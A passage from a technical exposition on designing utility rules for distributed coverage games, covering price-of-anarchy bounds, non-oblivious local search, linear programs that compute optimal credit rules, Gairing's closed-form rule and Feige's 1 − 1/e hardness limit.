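| | B and C | A and D | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Crowding, s = 0.4 | A | A | 1 | 1.5 |
| | A | E | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the exchange game, getting from the poor allocation to the good one requires passing through an allocation with lower W, where both sensors watch B and nobody watches A. The potential counts the doubly watched area as 1.5, so it does not drop at this step. Sensor 1 moves first because its utility rises from 1 to 1.1, and sensor 2 moves next because its utility has fallen to 0.5. Double coverage adds nothing to welfare in itself, but it frees one of the two sensors to go somewhere else, a benefit that W does not include.

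In the crowding game, the same 1.5 leads sensor 2 to leave the optimum and share area A, which lowers welfare from 1.4 to 1. The identical-interest design would have kept it at E. So φ does worse than W in some games. But in any two-player covering game, every peak of φ has at least two thirds of the optimal welfare, while a peak of W can have only half.

*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) points out that the better guarantee does not require more information, because the utilities that achieve it depend only on the resources an agent can select. Gairing's *Covering Games* had already used this approach, giving players a payment for each element they cover, set by a utility-sharing function. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* counts it among the first works to treat the price of anarchy as a design objective and not only as something to analyse.

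### Non-oblivious local search

Algorithm designers have used the same technique since the 1990s in problems without players. An ordinary local search makes small changes to a solution as long as they improve the objective. A non-oblivious local search instead makes changes that improve an auxiliary function, chosen so that poor solutions are no longer local optima. Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, credit the technique to Paola Alimonti and to Sanjeev Khanna, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Umesh Vazirani.

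Their own problem is to choose a set of elements that maximises a monotone submodular function subject to a matroid constraint. A matroid is a family of permitted sets that generalises the condition "at most one element from each group", so the problem includes welfare games with diminishing returns. With the auxiliary function, a local search that exchanges one element at a time guarantees 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 of the optimum instead of half, so the price of anarchy falls from 2 to about 1.58.

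Searching more widely on the original objective helps much less. *The Power of Local Search* (2012), by the same two researchers, shows that for coverage problems, an ordinary search that exchanges up to k of n chosen sets at once attains a ratio of only (n − 1)/(2n − 1 − k). For 100 chosen sets and exchanges of up to ten, this is 0.52. An ordinary search would need exchanges of up to 43 sets to beat 1 − 1/e, which a search on the auxiliary function achieves by exchanging one set at a time.

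The auxiliary function rewards solutions that remain good when some of their elements disappear, as may happen when the search later exchanges them. In the language of games, a player's credit comes from an imaginary experiment:

1. Draw a probability p between 0 and 1 from the density eᵖ/(e − 1), which favours larger values.
2. Keep each of the other players with probability p and remove the rest.
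3. Credit the player with the welfare it adds to those who remain, averaged over all outcomes.

If p were always 1, this would be the marginal-contribution rule, and if p were always 0, each player would receive the welfare it produces alone; the experiment mixes the two. In a covering problem, a player that shares a resource with k − 1 others adds something only if all the others are removed, so f(k) is the average of (1 − p)^(k−1). That gives f(2) ≈ 0.418, f(3) ≈ 0.254 and f(4) ≈ 0.180. In the two-player example, t is the chance of removing the other player.

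These credits agree exactly with the rule that Paccagnan and colleagues give for covering games with any number of players. The table compares what different rules make the players climb in a covering problem:

| Rule | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | F(4) | Price of anarchy, any number of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Filmus and Ward's credits | 1 | 1.418 | 1.672 | 1.852 | 1.58 |
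| Equal share | 1 | 1.5 | 1.833 | 2.083 | 2 |
| Full value to everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | unbounded |

The last rule fails because n players may all choose the same resource worth 1 when each could have a separate resource of the same value to itself. The second rule allows for any number of players but does slightly worse when there are only two. With t ≈ 0.418, the worst exchange game has a ratio of 1.58, compared with 1.5 for t = 1/2.

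Filmus and Ward's proof is similar to the one that bounds the identical-interest design by 2. Let a be an equilibrium under the new credits and o an optimal allocation. Let T be the random group that remains when we apply the experiment to all the players in a, and let E[W(T)] be its average welfare.

1. No player gains by switching to its optimal action. By diminishing returns, the players' total credit at a is therefore at least the total credit their optimal actions would earn on top of a.
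2. Each of those actions earns the average welfare it adds to T. By diminishing returns and monotonicity, the total is at least W(o) − E[W(T)].
3. The total credit at a equals (e/(e − 1)) · W(a) − E[W(T)]. The density in the experiment is the one that makes this equation hold for every submodular W.
4. The term E[W(T)] cancels, which leaves W(o) ≤ (e/(e − 1)) · W(a).

In the earlier proof, the full allocation a takes the place of T, and the factor is 2.

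When returns diminish only mildly, the guarantee improves further. For welfare with curvature c, Filmus and Ward adjust the density and attain a share (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum. For c = 1/2, the ratio of the optimum to the attained welfare is 1.27, compared with 1.5 from Vetta's bound for valid utility games. If c is unknown, their algorithm can try a range of values and keep the best result.

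No efficient algorithm can do better than 1 − 1/e on all these problems unless P = NP, by a theorem of Uriel Feige. *Local Search for Max-Sum Diversification* (2016) notes that this limit applies even when the objective is an explicitly given coverage function. When every player has the same actions, a greedy algorithm that picks one set after another reaches this limit, as Filmus and Ward point out. The auxiliary function is needed when the action sets differ, because the greedy algorithm then guarantees only 1/2.

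Such a function can be harder for a search program to use than for a group of players. For a general submodular objective, evaluating the function exactly requires the objective's value on exponentially many subsets, so Filmus and Ward estimate it from random samples. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) removes the need for randomness with another non-oblivious search, whose guarantee comes as close to 1 − 1/e as desired. The best previous deterministic guarantee was 0.5008. Players in a covering game avoid the problem because they only need to count the users of each resource and look up f.

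Reaching an equilibrium quickly is harder for the players than for the search. The search may take exponentially many steps to reach an exact local optimum, so Filmus and Ward accept an exchange only if it raises the auxiliary function φ by a minimum percentage. The search then ends in polynomial time with almost the same guarantee. A player that sees only its own resources cannot apply this test, because it does not know the total value of φ.

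The technique also works for minimisation problems such as set cover, where the task is to cover every element with sets of the lowest total weight. *A Local Search-Based Approach for Set Covering* (2022) shows that a non-oblivious local search that exchanges very few sets at a time comes arbitrarily close to the classical guarantee of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum weight, where k is the size of the largest set.

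## Computing the best utility rule by linear programming

Finding the best rule for two players in a covering problem required choosing one number and checking two small games. With twenty players and f(1) set to 1, the designer has nineteen numbers to choose, and infinitely many games could be the worst one. Paccagnan and colleagues used linear programs both to compute the exact price of anarchy of a given rule and to find the rule that minimises it. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software quickly solves programs with thousands of unknowns.

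### Why smoothness arguments favour equal shares

The smoothness inequality of Roughgarden, which gave the factor of two for valid utility games, is

Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a) for all allocations a and o.

Its bound of (1 + μ)/λ, for utilities that sum to no more than the welfare, comes from applying it to an equilibrium a and an optimal allocation o:

W(a) ≥ Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) ≥ Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a),

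The first step drops the difference between the welfare and the players' total utility. That difference is zero under budget balance but can be large otherwise.

Paccagnan and colleagues proved that, whatever the welfare function, the equal-share rule gets the best smoothness bound of all the rules that the smoothness argument covers. If one rule's credits are at least as high as another's, any λ and μ that satisfy the inequality for the lower credits also satisfy it for the higher ones, because raising credits can only increase the left side and doesn't change the right. Raising credits therefore never worsens the bound, and the designer can keep raising them until the total utility equals the welfare, which happens at f(j) = w(j)/j. But doubling all credits changes nobody's behaviour, so the bound can improve even when the equilibria stay the same.

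Covering problems show how much this matters. If the utilities sum to no more than the welfare, then f(1) ≤ 1 and f(n) ≤ 1/n. Two games with a single resource of value 1 limit λ and μ:

- If nobody uses the resource in a and one player uses it in o, the inequality becomes f(1) ≥ λ.
- If n − 1 players use it in a and only the remaining player uses it in o, the inequality becomes f(n) ≥ λ − μ.

Hence λ ≤ 1 and μ ≥ λ − 1/n, so (1 + μ)/λ is at least 2 − 1/n. Smoothness arguments cannot give a better bound for any rule, and this bound approaches 2 as n grows. The credits of Filmus and Ward satisfy the condition on total utility and have a price of anarchy of 1.58 for any number of players.

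With three players, the ranking is already wrong. The middle rule in this table is the optimal one, and its values come from the design program derived further on:

| Rule for three players | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Best smoothness bound | Exact price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Optimal rule | 1 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

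A designer who trusted the smoothness bounds would choose equal shares and get the second-best rule.

### Generalised smoothness

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, put the discarded difference back into the inequality. (The journal version is *Methodologies for Quantifying and Optimizing the Price of Anarchy* (2024).) A game is (λ, μ)-generalised smooth, with λ > 0 and μ > −1, if

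Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + [W(a) − Σᵢ Uᵢ(a)] ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a) for all allocations a and o.

The price of anarchy is again at most (1 + μ)/λ. Let a be an equilibrium and o an optimal allocation. No player gains by switching to its action in o, so Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(a) for every i. Adding these inequalities shows that the left side is at most W(a), so W(a) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a). Rearranging gives W(o) ≤ ((1 + μ)/λ) · W(a).

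The proof needs no condition on the sum of the utilities, so it also covers rules whose utilities sum to more than the welfare. If the utilities sum to exactly W(a), the bracket is zero and the two definitions agree. Otherwise the generalised bound is at least as good as the original wherever both apply. Chandan and colleagues note that their inequality is closest in form to the one Gairing used for covering problems. Filmus and Ward's proof also fits this inequality, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/(e − 1), which gives their factor of e/(e − 1).

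The best generalised bound stays the same if the designer multiplies all utilities by one positive constant or adds a constant to any player's utility. These changes do not affect the equilibria, so they should not affect a good bound. Multiplying each player's utility by a different positive constant also preserves the equilibria, but it can change the bound, as Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*. They are concerned with players whose utilities have no common unit, as is usual for people. In a distributed welfare game every player uses the same f, so the credits have a common unit and the problem does not arise.

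### Sorting resources into types

A bound for a class of games has to hold for every game in the class, and the class is infinite. Paccagnan and colleagues reduced it to a finite list of resource types in four steps.

1. As before, each player keeps only its actions in the worst equilibrium a and in the optimum o. The allocation a remains an equilibrium because the players have fewer alternatives.
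2. All resource values are multiplied by the constant that makes W(a) = 1. The price of anarchy is then simply W(o).
3. Each resource gets a type (k, x, m). Here k players use it only in the equilibrium, m players use it only in the optimum, and x players use it in both. The total value of all resources of one type is θ(k, x, m).
4. The n equilibrium conditions, one for each player, give way to their sum, Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) ≥ Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

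The fourth step allows more games, since one player's gain from switching may now offset another's loss. This could make the result too pessimistic, but it does not.

Only the total values θ are needed to calculate everything else. A resource of value 1 and type (k, x, m) contributes the following amounts:

| Quantity | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium welfare, W(a) | w(k + x) |
| Optimal welfare, W(o) | w(m + x) |
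| Total utility in the equilibrium, Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) | (k + x) · f(k + x) |
| Total utility from switching alone, Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | x · f(k + x) + m · f(k + x + 1) |

In the last row, each of the x players keeps using the resource after switching, so the number of users stays at k + x. Each of the m players joins the resource and receives f(k + x + 1). The k players leave and receive nothing from it. Subtracting the last row from the one above it cancels the x · f(k + x) terms and leaves k · f(k + x) − m · f(k + x + 1).

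The price of anarchy is now the value of a linear program whose unknowns are the totals θ(k, x, m) ≥ 0:

maximise Σ w(m + x) · θ(k, x, m)

subject to Σ [k · f(k + x) − m · f(k + x + 1)] · θ(k, x, m) ≥ 0

and Σ w(k + x) · θ(k, x, m) = 1.

The sums run over all types with 1 ≤ k + x + m ≤ n. If k + x = n, then m = 0, so the undefined value f(n + 1) has no effect. The program applies to any w with positive values and any f with f(1) > 0. It needs only an upper bound on the number of players, because a game with fewer players can be treated as one where the extra players have nothing to choose.

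To study covering problems, Justin Ward had already sorted resources this way in his 2012 doctoral thesis on local search. All three counts matter, as an earlier program by Vittorio Bilò for routing with affine delays shows. It records how many players use a resource in each allocation, but not how many use it in both. For two players, it gives a bound of 2.5, while the exact price of anarchy is 2. One of the two constraints that determine this bound describes a road with two users in the equilibrium and a different user in the optimum, which is impossible with only two players.

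### Evaluating a given rule

The program has about n³/6 unknowns but only two constraints besides θ ≥ 0. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each of its unknowns. Here, the dual has two unknowns, ν for the equilibrium condition and ρ for the scaling of welfare:

minimise ρ, with ν ≥ 0,

subject to w(m + x) − ρ · w(k + x) + ν · [k · f(k + x) − m · f(k + x + 1)] ≤ 0 for every type (k, x, m).

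It is easy to see that this gives a valid bound. Take any ν and ρ that satisfy the constraints, multiply each constraint by the θ of its type in some game, and add them up. The result is

W(o) − ρ · W(a) + ν · [Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0.

The bracket is nonnegative at an equilibrium, so W(o) ≤ ρ · W(a). By linear programming duality, the smallest such ρ equals the largest W(o) in the first program. The dual is also generalised smoothness in another notation. Dividing the generalised inequality by λ and writing ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 + μ)/λ gives the constraint above for each resource type.

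Most of the constraints are redundant. Fix the number of users in the equilibrium, j = k + x, and in the optimum, l = m + x. The constraint then becomes

w(l) − ρ · w(j) + ν · [j · f(j) − l · f(j + 1) + x · (f(j + 1) − f(j))] ≤ 0.

The left side changes linearly with x, so the constraint is tightest at the smallest possible x if f falls from j to j + 1, and at the largest if f rises. Dropping the intermediate values of x leaves 2n² + 1 constraints. For twenty players, that is 801 instead of 1,770, and if f never increases, 440 are enough.

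In some cases ν is known in advance, so no solver is needed. For the equal-share rule with diminishing returns, ν = 1, and the price of anarchy is the largest of about n² numbers that depend only on w and f.

According to Paccagnan and colleagues, earlier linear programs based on smoothness grew exponentially with the numbers of players and actions. The size of their own program does not depend on the number of actions, and using it does not require guessing the form of the worst game beforehand.

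### Finding the best rule

To find the best rule, the designer makes f(1), …, f(n) unknowns as well. The constraints then contain products such as ν · f(3), in which both factors are unknown, so the program is no longer linear. But ν and f never appear except multiplied together. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore define a new rule g(j) = ν · f(j) and solve for g directly:

minimise ρ over g(1), …, g(n) and ρ,

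subject to w(m + x) − ρ · w(k + x) + k · g(k + x) − m · g(k + x + 1) ≤ 0 for every type (k, x, m).

This program is linear and has n + 1 unknowns. Replacing f with g does not affect the result, because multiplying a rule by a positive constant does not change the equilibria. The constant cannot be zero, since the constraint for type (0, 0, 1) is g(1) ≥ 1. The solution g is an optimal rule, and the smallest ρ is its price of anarchy.

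The program is small enough that Chandan and colleagues solved it for 100,000 random welfare functions, and they have published software for it. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019), by the same three researchers, gives the corresponding two programs for minimising costs. The one that evaluates a rule has two unknowns, and the one that optimises it has n + 1. Singh and Brown absorb the multipliers in the same way for players who observe only some of the other players, in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026).

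### Two players by hand

With two players there are nine types. In a covering problem, where w(1) = w(2) = 1, the design program has these constraints, with the rule again written as f:

| Type (k, x, m) | Users in the equilibrium | Users in the optimum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | nobody | one player | f(1) ≥ 1 |
| (0, 0, 2) | nobody | both | 2f(1) ≥ 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | one player | the same player | ρ ≥ 1 |
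| (0, 2, 0) | both | both | ρ ≥ 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | one player | both | ρ ≥ 1 − f(2) |
| (1, 0, 0) | one player | nobody | ρ ≥ f(1) |
| (2, 0, 0) | both | nobody | ρ ≥ 2f(2) |
| (1, 0, 1) | one player | the other player | ρ ≥ 1 + f(1) − f(2) |
| (1, 1, 0) | both | one player | ρ ≥ 1 + f(2) |

Adding the last two constraints gives 2ρ ≥ 2 + f(1). Since f(1) ≥ 1, ρ is at least 3/2. The values f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1/2 satisfy all nine constraints with ρ = 3/2, so they are optimal. This agrees with the result from the exchange and crowding games, whose resources have the types that matter here. In the exchange game, areas A and B have type (1, 0, 1), because each has one user in the equilibrium and a different one in the optimum. In the crowding game, area A has type (1, 1, 0). In both games, the areas that nobody watches in the equilibrium have type (0, 0, 1).

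A different welfare function changes only the numbers in the linear program. If each sensor detects an event half the time, w(2) is 1.5, so the last constraint becomes 1.5ρ ≥ 1 + f(2), while the one above it stays the same. With f(1) = 1, both hold with equality when f(2) = 0.8 and ρ = 1.2, and the remaining constraints are also satisfied. The price of anarchy is 1.25 under the equal-share rule, where f(2) = 0.75, and 1.5 under the marginal-contribution rule, where f(2) = 0.5.

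Under this optimal rule, two sensors on one area of value 1 receive a total credit of 1.6 but produce a welfare of 1.5. The original smoothness argument does not cover such a rule unless the designer scales the credits down. Even then, the best bound it gives is 1.27, so the optimal rule would again rank behind equal shares.

### The worst game has its resources in rings

The bound is exact only if some game attains it. The program replaces the n equilibrium conditions with their sum, so its solution might describe a game in which one player would gain by changing its action. Paccagnan and colleagues ruled this out by constructing a game in which all players are in the same position.

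For each type with a positive θ, n resources of value θ/n lie on a ring, numbered clockwise from 1 to n. In the equilibrium, player i uses k + x consecutive resources, starting with resource i. In the optimum, player i uses m + x consecutive resources, starting m places before resource i, so the two sets share exactly x resources. Every resource on the ring then has k + x users in the equilibrium and m + x in the optimum, as its type requires.

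Rotating the rings by one place turns each player's situation into the next player's, so all players gain or lose the same amount by switching to their optimal actions. The sum of these gains is not positive, so no player gains by switching, and the allocation is an equilibrium. Replacing the individual equilibrium conditions with their sum therefore loses nothing.

Chandan and colleagues showed that two rings are always enough. For a given rule, each constraint of the evaluation program restricts the point (ν, ρ) to one side of a line in the plane. The lowest permitted point lies where two of these lines meet, and the types corresponding to those lines give the two rings.

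The optimal three-player covering rule, with f(1) = 1, f(2) = 3/7 and f(3) = 2/7, gives a small example. Areas 1, 2 and 3 form one ring, and each is worth 1 and has type (2, 0, 1). Areas D1, D2 and D3 form the other ring, and each is worth 4/7 and has type (0, 0, 1).

| Sensor | Equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | areas 1 and 2 | areas 3 and D1 |
| 2 | areas 2 and 3 | areas 1 and D2 |
| 3 | areas 3 and 1 | areas 2 and D3 |

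In the equilibrium, each sensor shares two areas with one other sensor and receives a credit of 2 × 3/7 = 6/7. If sensor 1 switched alone, it would join two others on area 3 for a credit of 2/7 and watch D1 alone for 4/7. Its total would still be 6/7, so it would not gain by switching alone, and neither would the others. Welfare is 3 in the equilibrium and 3 + 3 × 4/7 = 33/7 in the optimum, so the ratio is 11/7, or about 1.57. The worst case does not depend on ties, because if the D areas are worth slightly less than 4/7, each sensor strictly loses by moving and the ratio is only slightly lower.

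No other rule does better with three players. The design program's constraints for types (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) are

ρ ≥ 1 + f(1) − f(2), ρ ≥ 1 + 2f(2) − f(3) and ρ ≥ 1 + 2f(3).

Multiplying the three constraints by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and adding them cancels f(2) and f(3) and leaves ρ ≥ 1 + (4/7) · f(1). Since f(1) ≥ 1, ρ is at least 11/7.

### Several kinds of resource

Resources in a single system may have different welfare functions. For example, one sensor may be enough for some areas, while others benefit from a second. The designer then needs a separate rule for each kind of resource. The evaluation program still applies, with one set of constraints for each kind, but all the sets share the same ν and ρ.

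Rules that work well separately can work badly together because they share ν. Suppose that some resources have covering welfare and the rule f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1/2, while others have linear welfare and credit every user with half the resource's value. With two players, the price of anarchy is 3/2 if all resources are covering and 1 if all are linear. In the exchange game, let A and B be covering resources worth 1 and let C and D be linear resources worth s. Sensor 1 would get only 1/2 + s/2 by switching from A to B and C, so it stays where it is for any s up to 1. At s = 1, the optimum is worth 4 and the equilibrium 2, a ratio of 2. Too few players choose the linear resources because the credits for them are too small compared with those for the covering resources. Chandan and colleagues give a three-player congestion example in which two kinds of resource have a price of anarchy of 2.5 and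 2.0 separately and 2.6 together.

The rules from the design program avoid this problem because each already includes its multiplier, so ν = 1 works for every kind of resource at once. The largest of the separate values of ρ then satisfies all the constraints. A designer can therefore solve one small program for each kind of resource, and the price of anarchy of the mixed system is that of the worst kind. The designer must use the credits as the program returns them, because rescaling each rule so that f(1) = 1 can bring the problem back in a mixed system, although it is harmless with only one kind of resource.

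Within each kind, credits are proportional to the resource's value. Paccagnan and colleagues report that no other dependence on value would improve the guarantee.

### Players who do not reach a pure equilibrium

The linear programs cover only pure Nash equilibria, but the same bounds hold for coarse correlated equilibria, which include pure, mixed and correlated equilibria as special cases. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over allocations in which no player could raise its average utility by committing in advance to one fixed action. When players use no-regret learning rules, the empirical distribution of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

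The proof of the generalised bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no player can raise its average utility by committing to oᵢ, its action in the optimum o, so the average of Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) is at most zero. Averaging the generalised inequality over the distribution of a, with o fixed, therefore shows that the average welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal welfare.

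This argument uses only the sum over all players, so it still holds if some players would gain by deviating, as long as others would lose at least as much in total. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, call such a distribution an average coarse correlated equilibrium. They used linear programming duality to prove that the best bound from the original smoothness inequality equals the price of anarchy over these distributions. Chandan and colleagues state that the same proof works for the generalised inequality.

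In a single game, the looser equilibrium notions can include worse outcomes. Nadav and Roughgarden describe a game with two jobs and two machines in which the worst average coarse correlated equilibrium has a cost 16/9 ≈ 1.78 times the optimum, while no coarse correlated equilibrium has a cost more than 1.63 times the optimum. But over the whole class of distributed welfare games with at most n players, every notion from pure to average coarse correlated equilibrium has the same price of anarchy, because the ring construction shows that pure equilibria can be as bad as the generalised bound allows, and no average coarse correlated equilibrium can be worse. One rule is therefore optimal for all these kinds of behaviour, and the designer does not need to know which one to expect.

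## Covering problems: the optimal rule in closed form

Gairing lists several well-known covering problems, where w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1. In max-k-cover, k players choose from the same collection of sets and try to cover as many points as possible. In a satisfiability game, each player is a logical variable that chooses true or false and covers the clauses this choice satisfies. Because w is constant, the linear programs of the previous section reduce to a few inequalities, which a designer can solve by hand for any number of players.

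### The price of anarchy of a given rule

For any rule with f(1) = 1 and no negative credits, Paccagnan and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy with at most n players is

1 + max { (j+1)·f(j+1) − 1, j·f(j) − f(j+1), j·f(j+1) },

where the maximum covers all three expressions and every j from 1 to n − 1.

A simple game attains each expression. In each game, every player has a spare resource that only they can use, but it is worth slightly too little to attract them.

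- For the first expression, j + 1 players share a resource worth 1 and receive f(j+1) each. Their spares are worth f(j+1) each. If all of them moved to their spares, welfare would change from 1 to (j+1)·f(j+1).
- For the second, n resources worth 1 lie on a ring and each player uses j consecutive ones, so each resource has j users and each player receives j·f(j). A player could instead join one ring resource that it does not use yet, for a credit of f(j+1), and take a spare worth j·f(j) − f(j+1). If all players switched, each to a different ring resource, welfare would change from n to n·[1 + j·f(j) − f(j+1)].
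- For the third, j + 1 players again share a resource worth 1, but one of them stays there in the optimum while the other j move to spares worth f(j+1). Welfare would rise from 1 to 1 + j·f(j+1).

No other type of resource gives a tighter constraint. If several players use a resource only in the optimum, they add no more welfare than one would, but they make switching more attractive and so make a bad equilibrium harder to sustain. The same reasoning applies to types in which more than one player uses the resource in both allocations.

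If credits never rise with the number of users, only the second expression and (n − 1)·f(n) matter. Under the marginal-contribution rule, f(2) = 0, so the second expression is 1 at j = 1 and the price of anarchy is 2 for any n ≥ 2, the same as for the identical-interest design. Under the equal-share rule, the second expression is 1 − 1/(j+1), which is largest at j = n − 1, and the price of anarchy is 2 − 1/n.

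### Deriving Gairing's rule

Write the price of anarchy as 1 + χ. The designer wants the credits f(2), …, f(n) that make χ as small as possible, subject to

j·f(j) − f(j+1) ≤ χ for j = 1, …, n − 1, and (n − 1)·f(n) ≤ χ.

Each credit appears in two of these inequalities, and raising it relaxes one and tightens the other, the same trade-off as with two players. Gairing balanced these effects by making all n inequalities hold with equality, which gives the recursion

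f(1) = 1, f(j+1) = j·f(j) − χ.

The last condition, (n − 1)·f(n) = χ, then determines χ.

With three players, f(2) = 1 − χ and f(3) = 2(1 − χ) − χ = 2 − 3χ. The last condition is 2(2 − 3χ) = χ, so χ = 4/7. This gives f = (1, 3/7, 2/7) and a price of anarchy of 11/7, in agreement with the linear program.

For general n, multiply the inequality for each j by 1/j!, multiply the last one by 1/((n−1)·(n−1)!), and add them all up. The credits f(2), …, f(n) cancel, which leaves 1 ≤ χ·D with

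D = 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(n−1)! + 1/((n−1)·(n−1)!).

No rule can therefore have a χ below 1/D. Gairing's rule attains this value, since all its inequalities hold with equality. Solving the recursion gives the closed form

f(j) = (j−1)! · (1/D) · [1/j! + 1/(j+1)! + … + 1/(n−1)! + 1/((n−1)·(n−1)!)],

where only the last term in the bracket remains when j = n. The price of anarchy is 1 + 1/D.

As n grows, D approaches e − 1, and the price of anarchy approaches e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. The credits approach

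f(j) = (j−1)! · [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j−1)!)] / (e − 1),

which are the credits that Filmus and Ward's random experiment produces. A designer who has no bound on the number of players can use these limiting values.

| Players, n | Optimal rule | Equal share | Identical interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.571 | 1.667 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.581 | 1.750 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.582 | 1.800 | 2 |
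| 10 | 1.582 | 1.900 | 2 |
| Limit | 1.582 | 2 | 2 |

The optimal rule's price hardly changes after four players, while the equal-share rule gradually loses its advantage over the identical-interest design.

Gairing considered only rules whose credits never rise with the number of users and whose total credit to a resource's users never exceeds the resource's value. Paccagnan and colleagues found numerically that dropping both conditions does not improve the optimum, and noted that a formal proof is possible. The weighted sum above provides such a proof, because it uses neither condition.

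The recursion computes the credits more accurately when run backwards, as f(j) = (χ + f(j+1))/j, starting from f(n) = χ/(n − 1). Each forward step multiplies the rounding error by j. If χ is rounded to 0.582, the forward recursion gives a credit of −0.12 for eight users, while the correct limiting value is 0.08.

### What the rule pays for a covered resource

The backward recursion also shows how the rule treats a crowd. Multiplying it by j gives j·f(j) = χ + f(j+1), and the left side is the total credit that j players receive for sharing a resource of value 1. With no bound on the number of players, the credits are:

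| Users of the resource | Optimal rule, each | Optimal rule, total | Equal share, each | Marginal contribution, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.836 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.762 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.721 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.640 | 0.100 | 0 |

The total falls from 1 towards χ ≈ 0.58 as more players choose the same resource. Under equal shares it stays at 1, and under marginal contributions it drops to 0 when a second player joins.

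As in the exchange game, the optimal rule gives a player some utility for joining a covered resource because this may push an earlier user towards an uncovered one. This utility is lower than an equal share so that players leave crowded resources more readily. When ten players use a resource worth 1, each receives 0.064 and will leave for any uncovered resource worth more than that. Under equal shares, the threshold would be 0.1.

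Most of the improvement comes from the first few credits. Giving a sole user 1, each of two users 1/3, and larger groups nothing lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 5/3. If the designer also gives credit to groups of three, but not to larger ones, the best credits per user are 1, 2/5 and 1/5 for one, two and three users, and the formula gives a price of anarchy of 1.6 for any number of players.

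### A game that no rule can improve

The weighted sum shows that every rule has some bad game, but the game may depend on the rule. Gairing found games that are equally bad for all rules at once. The resources are the nodes of a tree and are worth 1 each. Each edge of the tree is a player, who must choose one of the two nodes at its ends. One further player can choose only the root. The smallest interesting case has eleven resources and eleven players:

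| Level | Resources | Players who can reach each one | Users of each in the equilibrium | Users of each in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the equilibrium, every player on an edge chooses the upper node, which leaves the four bottom nodes empty. A player at a node with j users receives f(j). If it moved to its lower node, which has j − 1 users, it would still receive f(j), so it gains nothing by moving, whatever f is. If all the players on edges chose their lower nodes instead, they and the extra player at the root would cover all eleven resources rather than seven. The ratio is 11/7, the price of anarchy of the optimal rule for three players. Larger trees of the same kind have ratios that approach e/(e − 1).

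The ties are not essential. If the nodes at each level are worth slightly less than those above them, any rule with positive credits makes players strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio is only slightly lower.

The tree has eleven players, but its ratio matches the three-player price of anarchy because at most three players can reach any one resource. In the formulas, n can be the largest number of players who can reach any single resource, because the types in the linear program count only players who use the resource in one of the two allocations. The rule (1, 3/7, 2/7) therefore guarantees 7/11 of the optimal welfare in a town with a thousand sensors, provided no area is within range of more than three of them.

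### The same limit for efficient algorithms

Gairing's rule approaches a guarantee of 1 − 1/e. Feige (1998) proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, even for max-k-cover, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e + ε for any ε > 0 unless P = NP.

The proof converts a logical formula into a collection of sets. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) restates the conversion for max-k-cover. Either some k of the sets cover every point, or no k of them cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + ε of the points. An algorithm that guaranteed more than this fraction of the optimum could tell the two cases apart, which would solve an NP-hard problem.

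The number 1 − 1/e comes from the way these sets overlap. Feige's building block is a set of points that is randomly divided into k equal parts in many different ways. The k parts of a single division cover all the points. But if k parts come from k different divisions, each misses a given point with probability 1 − 1/k, so together they cover a share of about 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. This share is 0.651 for k = 10 and approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows. The logical formula determines whether a solver can pick parts from the same division or has to accept parts that overlap like random ones.

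The greedy algorithm is fast and attains 1 − 1/e, while trying every choice of k sets is exact but slow. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) concludes that essentially no trade-off is possible between the two, so a little more computing time does not improve much on 1 − 1/e.

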